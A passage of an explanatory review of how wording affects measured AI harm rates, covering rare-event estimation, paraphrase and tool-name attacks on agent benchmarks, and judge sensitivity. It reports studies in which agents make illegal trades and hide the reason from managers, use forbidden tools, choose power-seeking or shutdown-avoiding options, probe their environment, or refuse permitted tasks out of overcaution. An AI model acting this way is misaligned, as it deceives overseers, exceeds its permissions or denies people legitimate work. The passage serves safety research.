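The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the altered model, with each harmful answer weighted by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). To estimate it from *k* answers, the researchers add up the weights of the harmful ones and divide by *k*. Both probabilities are products of token probabilities, so the researchers can compute them exactly. The method requires only that the altered model could produce every harmful answer that the original could.

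Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the altered model does so with probability 0.5. If the alteration makes every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 250 of 500 answers from the altered model will be harmful, which gives an estimate of 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, the original model's true probability. The standard error is about 4.5% of the estimate. Sampling the original model directly would require about five million answers for the same precision, and a sample of 500 would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

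Real alterations don't raise the probability of every harmful answer equally. Suppose half of the original model's harmful answers begin with a warning that the activity is illegal. The altered model produces harmful answers without a warning 49.99% of the time and with one 0.01% of the time. The weights are now about 0.0001 for an answer without a warning and 0.5 for an answer with one. In 95% of runs, none of the 500 answers is a harmful answer with a warning, and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true value. In most of the remaining runs there is exactly one, and the estimate is about 0.00105, more than ten times too high. The average over many runs is still correct, but a single run will probably give a figure that is too low.

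The altered model therefore has to stay close to the original. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but it makes the weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues compared a range of altered models, some blended with the original, on a tenth of the requests and chose the one most likely to give stable estimates. They needed full access to each model's internal workings, so a company could use the method on its own commercial model, but an outside researcher with access only to the public service couldn't.

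### How accurate are the estimates?

The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 direct samples. It also worked for flattering agreement with the user and invented facts in answers to harmless questions. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the direct samples contained no harmful answer, since the direct estimate was then zero. That removed 26% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 73% for Phi-4. The smallest direct estimate above zero is one in 10,000, so the comparison does not test how well the method works for much rarer harms.

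Even the direct estimates are imprecise when harmful answers are rare. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05% to 0.18%.

Liu and colleagues, who propose a competing method, later found larger errors. They applied importance sampling to requests to Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples for each, and compared the average of five runs with the result from 10,000 direct samples. The estimate was 31% too low for a request about disinformation, 44% too low for one about harassment and 129% too high for one about illegal goods. But their altered model doesn't seem to have worked as intended. It gave harmful answers to the disinformation request 2.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the original model. Drawing 1,024 answers directly from the original model would typically have given an error of about 19%. The test is weak evidence against importance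 sampling, and errors of this size wouldn't matter much when a rewording changes the probability a thousandfold.

Importance-sampling estimates can become inaccurate if the definition of harm changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model produced toxic text, then reused the same samples with lower toxicity thresholds. The importance-sampling estimate was 3% too high under the original threshold and 58% too low under the lowest one. Its samples came from a model altered to produce highly toxic stories, which rarely wrote the milder ones that the lower threshold also counted. Liu and colleagues' own method draws every token from the original model, but copies partial stories that seem to be heading towards toxic text and drops some of the others, with weights to compensate. Its estimates stayed within 15% of those from direct sampling at every threshold.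 Importance sampling may therefore need new samples if the scoring rule changes.

The closest evidence for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 comes from a study of a different problem. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated how often a random input to very small models makes one particular token the top-scoring next token. Methods that search for such inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The best method depended on how heavily underestimates, which can hide a real danger, were weighted against overestimates, which can cause false alarms. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the whole field as "still in its infancy".

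### Twenty-five rewrites of each request

Estimates that took less compute made it possible to test many wordings. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of the 309 requests it did not refuse, which gave 7,725 prompts. They asked it only to paraphrase, not to get past the models' safety training. They then used 500 samples from the altered model to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each prompt.

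Rewriting often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. The paper gives figures for two requests chosen at random, one about demeaning a person because of their gender and one about spreading hostility towards foreigners:

| Request | Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewrites | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 | 300 million |
| Gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 | 10,000 |
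| Gender | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 | undefined |
| Foreigners | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 | 200,000 |
| Foreigners | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 | 2 million |
| Foreigners | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 | 2,250 |

The higher probabilities are easy to check. At 0.19, about one answer in five is harmful, so a few dozen direct samples would be enough. The probabilities for the original wordings are much less certain. At 5.0 × 10⁻¹², a researcher would need 200 billion direct samples to expect a single harmful answer. If 10,000 direct samples contain none, the probability is probably below 0.0003, but it could be anywhere below that. For Phi-4 and the request about gender, direct sampling could therefore confirm only that the ratio is at least 5. The figure of 300 million depends on the estimator.

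The estimator is least reliable for figures like 5.0 × 10⁻¹². With 500 samples, that estimate means the weights of all the harmful answers added up to only 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. The altered model wrote harmful answers that the original would almost never write, so these samples are weak evidence about any harmful answers that the original would phrase in its own way. The true probability may be much higher, as in the example of the missing warnings. The estimate of exactly 0 for Qwen2.5-7B has a similar problem. At temperature 1 the model gives every possible answer some probability, so the zero most likely means that the 500 samples included no harmful answer.

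The request about foreigners is stronger evidence. Even if Llama-3.1-8B's true probability of answering the original wording harmfully were 0.0003, the worst rewrite, at 28%, would still be more than 900 times as likely to produce a harmful answer. Higher starting rates would make the ratios smaller, but the rise to 28% would still be real.

Angell and colleagues also checked the effect without importance sampling. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 direct samples with the original wording and 100 with the rewrite that had the highest estimate. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer, next to the result for the original wordings of all 313 requests after 10,000 samples:

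| Model | Original, 100 samples | Worst rewrite, 100 samples | Original, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% | 74.0% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% | 63.9% |

For Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, 100 samples of the worst rewrite drew harmful answers for about as large a share of requests as 10,000 samples of the original wording. These were new samples, so the bias from picking the worst wording doesn't explain the difference. This is the paper's best evidence that rephrasing matters, because it doesn't depend on estimates of tiny probabilities.

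The worst of many rewrites doesn't show what an ordinary rewrite does. Suppose the base-10 logarithms of the harm probabilities of different wordings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of wordings fall within a factor of ten of the typical one. The worst of 25 rewrites would then be about 90 times as likely to produce a harmful answer as the typical wording. A user who tries many phrasings might find the worst one, but someone who rephrases a request once probably won't, and that rewrite could just as well be safer than the original.

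Some rewrites also changed the meaning. Angell and colleagues describe the rewrites as generally equivalent to the originals, but one of their printed examples turns a request about beating up a neighbour into a request about confronting him, and another drops a customer's admission that the plan was to trick a shop. A model might reasonably be more willing to answer these milder versions, which could explain some of the largest shifts. The published examples are too few to show how many. The two requests in the table above kept their general aim in every rewrite shown.

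These models were also small and downloadable, and they answered only single questions, without extended reasoning. Rephrasing could have quite a different effect on a leading commercial model, which may have separate filters as well as safety training.

### Forecasting the worst request

A developer also needs to know about requests that aren't in the test. Angell and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one of *n* new requests will have a harm probability above some threshold *τ*. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of requests whose harm probability is at or below the threshold, then

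P(at least one above *τ*) = 1 − *F*(*τ*)ⁿ.

If 0.1% of requests are above the threshold, for example, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests is above it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. This holds if the new requests are independent draws from the same distribution as the tested ones.

To test the method, the researchers split the 7,725 rewrites at random, estimated *F* from 30% of them and accurately predicted the worst case in the remaining 70%. But the random split made prediction easier, because rewrites of the same request almost always ended up on both sides. With 25 rewrites per request, the chance that a given request has none in the 30% is about one in 7,500. The test therefore shows that the method can forecast the risk of new wordings of known requests. To show that it also works for new requests, the researchers would have to keep all the rewrites of some requests out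 of the 30%.

The formula also can't forecast a harm probability higher than the highest found in the test. If no tested request has a harm probability above 50%, the estimate of *F*(50%) is 1, and the forecast chance that any new request will exceed 50% is zero, however many there are. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

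They convert each request's harm probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score should be close to a straight line for the highest scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer requests. Put another way, whenever the number of requests grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest expected probability shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose that one request in 100 has a harm probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and the forecast continues the pattern:

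| One request in | Harm probability above | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

Extending the line magnifies small errors in the measured values. If the figure for one request in 1,000 had been 0.001% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for one in a million would have been 0.13% instead of 6.5%, about 50 times lower.

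Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the pre-trained versions of both. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. With 900 prompts and a forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the forecasts outside a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

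Jones and colleagues usually used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a telling keyword within it, as a proxy for harm, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer would have required repeated sampling. A model could word the same information in many other ways, so the probability of the fixed sentence can be far below the probability of harm. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those with the keyword. Their forecasts were more accurate in this experiment, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Angell and colleagues suggest that their own estimates could replace the proxies.

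The method also worked when only the system prompt changed. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The results might differ if the model had to act instead of picking an option.

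Both forecasts assume that future requests resemble the tested ones, but Jones and colleagues point out that people who misuse a model may adapt their requests to it. Even without such changes, a small test set can miss a rare kind of request. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the straight-line method on toxic prompts from real users. For each prompt, they measured the probability that the model's reply began with an offensive word, a much milder harm than help with a weapon. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters.

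The highest scores may curve upwards instead of following a straight line, or the test set may lack the kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. If such prompts make up 0.1% of the total, a test set of 250 has a 78% chance of including none of them. The line would then describe only the safer prompts.

An unusual wording can account for most of the harmful answers even if few people use it. Suppose a million people make the same harmful request, and the usual wordings produce a harmful answer one time in a million. If one person in 1,000 uses a wording with a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, those 1,000 people will receive about ten harmful answers, and everyone else will receive about one in total. A test of 300 requests drawn at random from the same population would have a 74% chance of not including the dangerous wording.

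## Does wording change what AI agents do?

These forecasts mostly give probabilities for written answers, but an agent can also act through tools such as an email account, a database or a trading system. At each step, the model reads its prompt and writes a short command that names a tool and fills in the details. A program carries out the command and adds the result to the prompt, which the model reads at the next step.

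Wording can affect an agent in more ways than it can affect a chatbot. An agent's choices can depend on tool names and details of the situation as well as on the user's request, and a word that changes its first step also changes much of what the model reads afterwards. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found that the structured format in which agents usually receive tool descriptions weakens refusal and contributes to harmful actions.

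Scoring also changes, because the harm is in what the agent does. A command to delete a record looks the same whether or not the user allowed the deletion. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that harm depends on how the authority an agent uses compares with the authority the user gave it, so a judge who sees only the agent's text can't assess it. Researchers also have to decide which acts count as harmful. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that tests often treat a blocked attempt as harmless, which hides models that keep trying.

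The action a study counts as commitment can greatly change its results. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested how readily 16 models would buy something without asking the user. A model counted as committed once it put the item in the shopping cart. For Llama-4-Maverick, counting only checkout or purchase would have lowered the rate of commitment on weak evidence from 77% to 10%.

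### One insider-trading scenario in 36 versions

*Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, an Aithos Foundation study (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), found one of the largest reported effects of wording on agents. It used a scenario from Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) in which the model plays a trading agent whose company is in danger of bankruptcy. The model receives a tip about a coming merger, along with a reminder that management disapproves of insider trading, and decides whether to trade on the tip.

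In the original study, GPT-4 often made the trade and then hid the reason from its manager. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) notes that how often it did this depended heavily on whether the standing instructions encouraged profit or discouraged the behaviour. Such instructions change what the company wants from the agent, so a well-behaved model should respond to them. Henselmans and Prinzhorn tested whether the rate would also change when the dilemma stayed the same.

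The experiment used 36 altered versions of the prompt, four for each of nine kinds of change. Some versions changed only the name of the agent, the manager, the company or the stock. Others changed the punctuation and formatting, or the sentence structure and wording, including small changes to numbers. In the rest, the whole scenario was rewritten. Each of seven models received each version 300 times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 10,800 runs per model. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the model made the illegal trade.

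The clearest result concerns Llama-3.3-70B and the name of the company. Aithos' *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, the full account of the experiment, gives these rates:

| Company name | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |
| WhiteStone Inc (the published scenario) | 77.3% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |

Chance can't explain a gap of 45 points, because the rates for four identical prompts with 300 runs each would typically span about 6 points. Across all versions, Llama's spread was 88.7 points, so at least one version had a rate of 88.7% or more and at least one had a rate of 11.3% or less. Aithos also ran the original scenario six times, with 300 trials each, and found far less variation. Six runs would tend to span a smaller range than 36 versions even if wording had no effect, but even 37 identical prompts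 would typically span only about 12 points.

DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral-Small-3.2 also had spreads of at least 70 points. Qwen3-235B was the fourth model that made illegal trades. Changes to the overall wording usually had the largest effects. Wording and formatting affected all four models, and all nine kinds of change affected Llama and DeepSeek. These results come from 36 tests at the 5% threshold, so the weakest are less certain than the result for company names.

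GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make the trade in every version, according to the full account. The foundation's summary describes their rates as "near-zero", so there may have been an isolated violation. No violations in 300 runs would mean the true rate for that version is probably below 1%. But the stated sampling settings could hide rare violations. At each step, the software kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. If a model gave more than 95% to the token that begins a refusal, no other token could appear at that step, however many times the researchers ran the prompt. The settings may also have differed for GPT-5, which doesn't let users choose the temperature.

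### What else did the new versions change?

The foundation's newsletter published the account without peer review. The data and code are public, but the altered scenarios are available only on request, to keep them out of training data. Readers therefore can't easily check whether every version preserves the dilemma.

One printed example suggests that some versions changed more than the wording. The rewrite turns a surprise merger into a major acquisition to be announced the next day, raises the stock's loss from 7% to 8% and replaces the names. The trading agent's name changes from Alpha to Gekko, the name of the corrupt financier in the film *Wall Street*. A model might trade more often because the name suggests a character who would. If the violation rate changes, the experiment can't show which of these edits caused it.

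The result for company names is more informative, because only the name changed. But names carry associations. "Phoenix" might suggest a bold rescue to a model playing an agent at a failing company, because a phoenix rises from its own ashes. This is speculation, and four names are too few to test it. A test would need a dozen names that suggest recovery and a dozen that don't, matched for length and familiarity. If the two groups had the same average rate of harmful output but the names within each group still differed widely, the association with recovery would not explain the differences.

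Shimizu and colleagues designed their shopping test to distinguish some of these changes. It includes 24 rewordings that keep the meaning of the user's instruction, eight edits to details that don't affect what the agent is permitted to do, such as the order of clauses, and five instructions that give the agent increasing freedom. A model's behavior should change with the level of freedom, but not with the rewordings or the irrelevant edits.

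A more serious limit is that the experiment used only one scenario. Running it tens of thousands of times gives precise rates for that scenario, but can't show whether Llama would react to company names when deciding, say, whether to delete a customer's files. Aithos concludes that models are unfit for any use involving moral judgement until they decide consistently across equivalent scenarios. The experiment supports the narrower claim that, for four of the seven models, a violation rate from one version of this scenario is a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

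The foundation's follow-up used the same scenario, so it has the same limit. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* describes a test of 200 new versions, 50 in each of four length groups, with each version run 100 times. Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade. *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, a brief account of the same work, reports that Llama 3.3 made it in over 85% of runs with the published text but only 1% with much shorter versions. Qwen 3's rate was about 31% with the published text and close to zero with much shorter or much longer versions.

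These results are weaker evidence about wording than they seem, because a much shorter version has to leave something out. If it leaves out some of the pressure on the company, that alone could lower the violation rate, since the original study found that pressure affects it. Versions close to the original in length mostly avoid this problem, and Llama's rates for those also varied widely. Aithos suspects that newer models fail on the published text because it was in their training data, but the experiment doesn't test that.

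### Renaming tools on three benchmarks

Karamchandani and colleagues ran a more controlled test of wording, using benchmarks in which an attacker tries to make an agent do something harmful. Their measure is

change = attack success rate with the altered text − attack success rate with the original text,

for the same model, when only the text that the agent reads changes. A positive number means that more attacks succeed with the altered text. The researchers don't expect the number to be exactly zero, since a tool's name gives the agent information. They want to know whether the score is stable enough to support a claim about the model's security in general.

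The wording changes fall into three types. A spelling change alters only letter case or punctuation, as when DNSPoisoning becomes DNS_Poisoning. A neutral change swaps one ordinary description for another, as when read_file becomes fetch_file. A cue change adds or removes words that signal a threat, as when DNSPoisoning becomes DNSConfiguration. If only cue changes affect the score, the agent is probably reacting to signs of danger. If neutral changes affect it as much, the agent is reacting to names more generally.

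The experiment consisted of 28,904 runs on three benchmarks. Agent Security Bench offers the agent a harmful tool, and 29 of its 36 harmful tools had names containing a word from the researchers' list of threat terms. The researchers gave 32 of these 36 tools neutral names. Nearly all the tool names in MCPTox were already neutral, so they added threat words instead. AgentDojo has no special harmful tool because its attacks try to misuse ordinary ones, so the researchers added threat words to the tool that the attack needed.

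| Benchmark and change | Model | Original | Altered | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench, threat words removed | GPT-5-mini | 36.67% | 48.34% | +11.67 (4.44 to 19.07) |
| Agent Security Bench, threat words removed | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.85% | 34.06% | +13.21 (6.33 to 21.10) |
| MCPTox, threat words added | GPT-5-mini | 32.02% | 21.02% | −11.00 (−15.60 to −6.57) |
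| MCPTox, threat words added | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.03% | 4.92% | −4.11 (−7.55 to −0.99) |
| AgentDojo, threat words added | GPT-4o-mini | 22.74% | 22.24% | −0.50 (−3.65 to 2.51) |

On both of the first two benchmarks, attacks succeeded more often when the tool's name sounded harmless. On MCPTox, the effect was about equally strong for Haiku and GPT-5-mini, with the log-odds of a successful attack dropping by 0.65 and 0.57. The effect looks much smaller for Haiku in percentage points because its attack success rate was low to begin with. Haiku's figure is also less certain because it rests on few successful attacks, which fell from 55 to 30 in 609 runs.

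Several checks supported the result on Agent Security Bench. Spelling changes had no detectable effect, and neither did neutral descriptions when the names stayed the same. The effect was at least 9.9 points whichever one of the 36 tools was left out. The rates in the table count only runs in which the agent used the harmful tool and never refused, since agents sometimes refuse in words and use the tool anyway. Counting every use of the tool gives similar increases of 14.07 and 13.05 points.

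On AgentDojo, the interval includes zero and excludes effects as large as those found with GPT-5-mini on the other two benchmarks. The researchers tested only one model there, an older one they hadn't used on the other benchmarks, so either the benchmark or the model could explain the difference. The new name may have affected useful work instead. The agent's success on ordinary tasks that needed the renamed tool fell by 5.36 points, but its success on tasks that didn't need the tool rose by 5.24 points, although nothing relevant to them had changed. The model behind the service may have changed during the test, so Karamchandani and colleagues treat the effect on useful work as only suggestive.

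### Did the agents react to the threat words?

One explanation is that words such as "poisoning" warn the agent. The MCPTox experiment tested this with a matched control, a set of neutral names with the same form as the threat names. The control was needed because the original names were short words such as "qubit" and "stone", while the threat names were longer, had more parts and were capitalized differently.

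On GPT-5-mini, the matched neutral names lowered the attack success rate by 8.54 points, which is 78% of the 11.00-point drop. The remaining 2.46 points could be due to chance, because the interval includes zero and two identical conditions in the same experiment differed by about 2 points. Two other sets of neutral names, which didn't match the threat names in form, lowered the rate by only 2 to 3 points. The form of the longer names seems to have made the attacks less successful, even without a threat word.

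Haiku showed the opposite pattern. The matched neutral names changed its rate by only 0.16 points, and the threat names lowered it by a further 3.94 points. This suggests that Haiku reacted to the threat words, but the result isn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Of the ten comparisons corrected this way, only the one between threat names and unmatched neutral names on GPT-5-mini remained significant. The researchers added the matched names after seeing the first results, but they settled the names and the analysis before running them.

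Agent Security Bench has no such control. The researchers tried to build one and found neutral names of the right form for 30 of the 32 renamed tools. In a blind check, only ten of these names still described the same function, so they dropped the test. The main experiment may have the same problem, because nobody had independently checked whether its neutral names described the same function either. An agent that reads "DNSConfiguration" may think the tool does routine maintenance. It would then be responding to false information about the tool and not just to a missing warning.

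The paper discloses other imperfections. The attack text on Agent Security Bench mentions the tool by name, so renaming the tool also changed that text. Making the descriptions neutral altered the attack's instruction for four tools and left one instruction ungrammatical, but this didn't affect the condition in which only names changed. On MCPTox, the researchers had to write their own scoring program and could apply it to only 203 of the 1,348 cases, and those 203 don't represent every category of attack. Judged by the published labels, the program caught 95.3% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the others. If those rates were the same for both sets of names, a true drop of 11.6 points would have been measured as 11.00.

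### Who chooses the words?

The practical meaning of these results depends on who controls the text. An attacker who supplies the tool can also give it a harmless-sounding name without extra effort. In that case, Karamchandani and colleagues argue, results with the original names on Agent Security Bench understate the danger by 11.67 to 13.21 points. They recommend reporting the highest success rate across the names tested as well as the change. That highest rate should come from fresh runs.

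If the benchmark's designer chose the name and a real attacker couldn't change it, the difference in scores between names reflects uncertainty in the measurement. When the score is 37% under one reasonable name and 48% under another, a developer shouldn't treat a difference of a few points between two models as established if each was tested with only one set of names. The 11-point gap doesn't mean that attackers can raise their success rate by that much. The researchers didn't test whether renaming would reverse a ranking of models.

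A company that runs an agent can use the wording of its tool descriptions as a safeguard. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) studied agents that pick a more powerful tool than the task needs. Adding each tool's privilege level and cost to its description lowered the rate of such choices by 19.3 percentage points on Qwen3.5-397B, from 38.4%, and by 3.3 points on GPT-5.2, from 5.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started at 1.5% and showed no measurable change. The added details gave the agents new facts, so the improvement isn't a sign of erratic behaviour.

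The safeguard didn't improve every measure. On DeepSeek-v3.2, the strict rate of unnecessary choices fell by 12.9 points, but a broader measure of risky tool use rose from 62.9% to 71.3%. The share of scenarios this model ended without using any tool fell from 32.7% with the original descriptions to 21.9% after the change, which gave it more opportunities to do something risky.

### Do other models and tests agree?

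Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment on the strongest models of 2026. The closest independent test of tool names, *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), gave 12 models a choice between a safe tool and a forbidden one that could do the same job. The instructions named the forbidden tool and explained the harm it would cause. The safe tool always returned an error, while messages increasingly pressured the agent to finish the task. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent used the forbidden tool at least once.

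When the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, the average score rose from 46.9% to 64.2%. The size of the effect varied widely:

| Model | Harmful-sounding name | Harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77.8% | 78.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 is also one of the models that refused to trade in the Aithos experiments, and its refusal was stable across more than 200 versions of the scenario. In the forbidden-tool tests, however, it often used the tool, and how often depended heavily on the tool's name. Stable behaviour in one scenario is therefore poor evidence of stable behaviour in another.

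The scores are high partly because each scenario gave the agent up to 156 turns to use the forbidden tool, so they can't be compared with rates from a single decision. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that models rely on obvious danger words instead of considering consequences. That fits the results, but the test had no matched neutral names, and on MCPTox such names reproduced most of the effect on GPT-5-mini. Some of the new names also describe the tool differently. For example, a name about forcing an escalation of privileges becomes one about enabling direct access to logs. The agent still had the full warning with either name, so a misleading name only partly excuses using the tool.

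Tool names seem to matter less when there is no danger to signal. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) tested ordinary jobs such as sending an email, with several tools available for each. Only six of 29 estimates of the effect of a tool's name had intervals that excluded zero, and one or two would be expected to by chance. In one task with tools that differed only in name, four of the models picked the first tool on the list in 79% to 96% of trials. A test that changes a tool's name therefore has to keep the tool's position in the list fixed, as Karamchandani and colleagues did.

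Stronger models can make the opposite mistake and refuse permitted work because it looks dangerous. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of related tasks that vary in how risky they look and whether the agent has permission to do them. GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe actions in 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 99.9% and 40.4%. Some of the unfinished tasks may have been too difficult, but in 16 of 17 set-ups the most common failure within a matched pair was to handle the forbidden task correctly and fail the permitted one. A test that counts only harmful actions can therefore miss much of the effect of a task's appearance. These results don't measure the effect of a small edit, because the tasks differ in content as well as wording.

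Small edits still affect some agents in 2026 studies. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave agents a workspace and either complete freedom or no stated goal, then reworded those instructions in a pilot of 80 runs with two models. One model spent 2.7 to 3.7 turns per run probing the limits of its environment with the original wordings, but only 0.0 to 0.1 with the rewordings. For Llama, the number rose from 0.13 to between 0.6 and 1.0. In another scenario, a Qwen model said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original wording, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. The pilot had only ten runs per wording, so most of these rates are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference between 0% and 100%. Few of these behaviours are harmful in themselves, and a larger study would need to test whether the rewordings also change how often agents cause damage.

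## Could the change lie in the scoring and not in the model?

A program can score some agent tests by checking what the agent did, such as whether it made a trade. Written answers need a judge, which can score two wordings of a prompt differently even when the model behaves the same way. Suppose a model refuses both wordings of a request, but begins the first refusal with "I'm sorry" and the second with "I won't help with that". A scoring rule that counts every answer without the word "sorry" as harmful would give the second wording a higher harm rate, although the model refused both. Chouldechova and colleagues list simple text matching of this kind among the judges used to score attacks.

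### When rigid scoring exaggerates the effect of wording

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The templates differed in the wording of the instructions, the labels on the options and the requested answer format.

The researchers scored the models in two ways. The first used conventional automatic methods. For multiple-choice questions, these compare the probabilities the model gives to the options, without using any text it would write. For questions about stories, they count the words the answer shares with the correct one, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the correct answer is "50 years". The second used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether the model's answer matched the correct one,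 given the question and both answers.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates under conventional scoring. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points when the judge scored the answers. Using the judge also made the ranking of the four open models more stable. The average rank correlation between templates (1 if two templates put the models in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated) rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a harder set of science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the choice of template still affected the models' order.

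Conventional automatic scoring worked well when it could recognise equivalent answers. On a set of maths problems, this method simplified each formula before comparing it with the correct one, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

Older models gave similar results. Llama-2-7B's standard deviation fell from 14 points to 1.8 when the judge did the scoring. This casts some doubt on the early formatting experiments, because Sclar and colleagues tested the same family of models. In their most extreme example, accuracy was 4.3%, far below random guessing. The scoring method may have failed to recognise correct answers, although a model with a strong preference for one wrong label could also score that low.

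Hua and colleagues also had three students mark 3,600 answers, covering 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Even with people doing the marking, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others on 27% of the questions, and on GPQA Diamond the figure was 48%. Some of these changes may be marking errors, but the students agreed closely on most of the benchmarks. On the other 73% of the questions overall, the answers were either correct under every template or wrong under every template, which the researchers take as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. Average accuracy hardly moved because gains and losses cancelled out, as they did when Salinas and Morstatter added a space to a prompt. If the same happened with harmful requests, the harm rate would be stable but the union rate would still be high.

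The study didn't test harmful requests, and its remedy doesn't fully apply to them. A judge who has the correct answer only needs to decide whether another answer means the same thing, but a judge of harm usually has no correct answer and must decide whether a text gives real help with a crime, which leaves more room for interpretation. Replacing a keyword rule with a language model therefore removes errors from keyword matching but adds errors in interpreting what counts as harmful.

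### Twelve sets of instructions for one judge

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, an April 2026 study by Xinran Zhang, measured that second source of error. Six models each answered 400 harmful requests once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same answers under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The sets covered four designs, each in three wordings. The designs differed in whether the judge assessed each claim in an answer separately or gave one overall verdict, and in whether it was given the role of an expert.

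DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge's instructions, while GPT-4.1's ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%. Averaged over the six models, the spread across all 12 sets of instructions was 13.4 points. The largest spread among three wordings of the same design averaged 10.8 points, so rewording alone produced most of the variation. Switching between claim-by-claim and overall judgement, or adding the expert role, changed the average rate by only 2 or 3 points.

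In every design, the third wording gave DeepSeek V3 the highest rate. Zhang suggests that some phrases make the judge stricter, but the experiment doesn't identify them.

The effect was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text, where the spread was 39.6 points, while no other category exceeded 5.4. It is debatable whether a close paraphrase of a song counts as harmful, so a small change in the judge's instructions can reverse the verdict. Zhou and colleagues didn't include copyright in their test of reworded requests, so this result probably overstates how much their harm rates depend on the judge's instructions.

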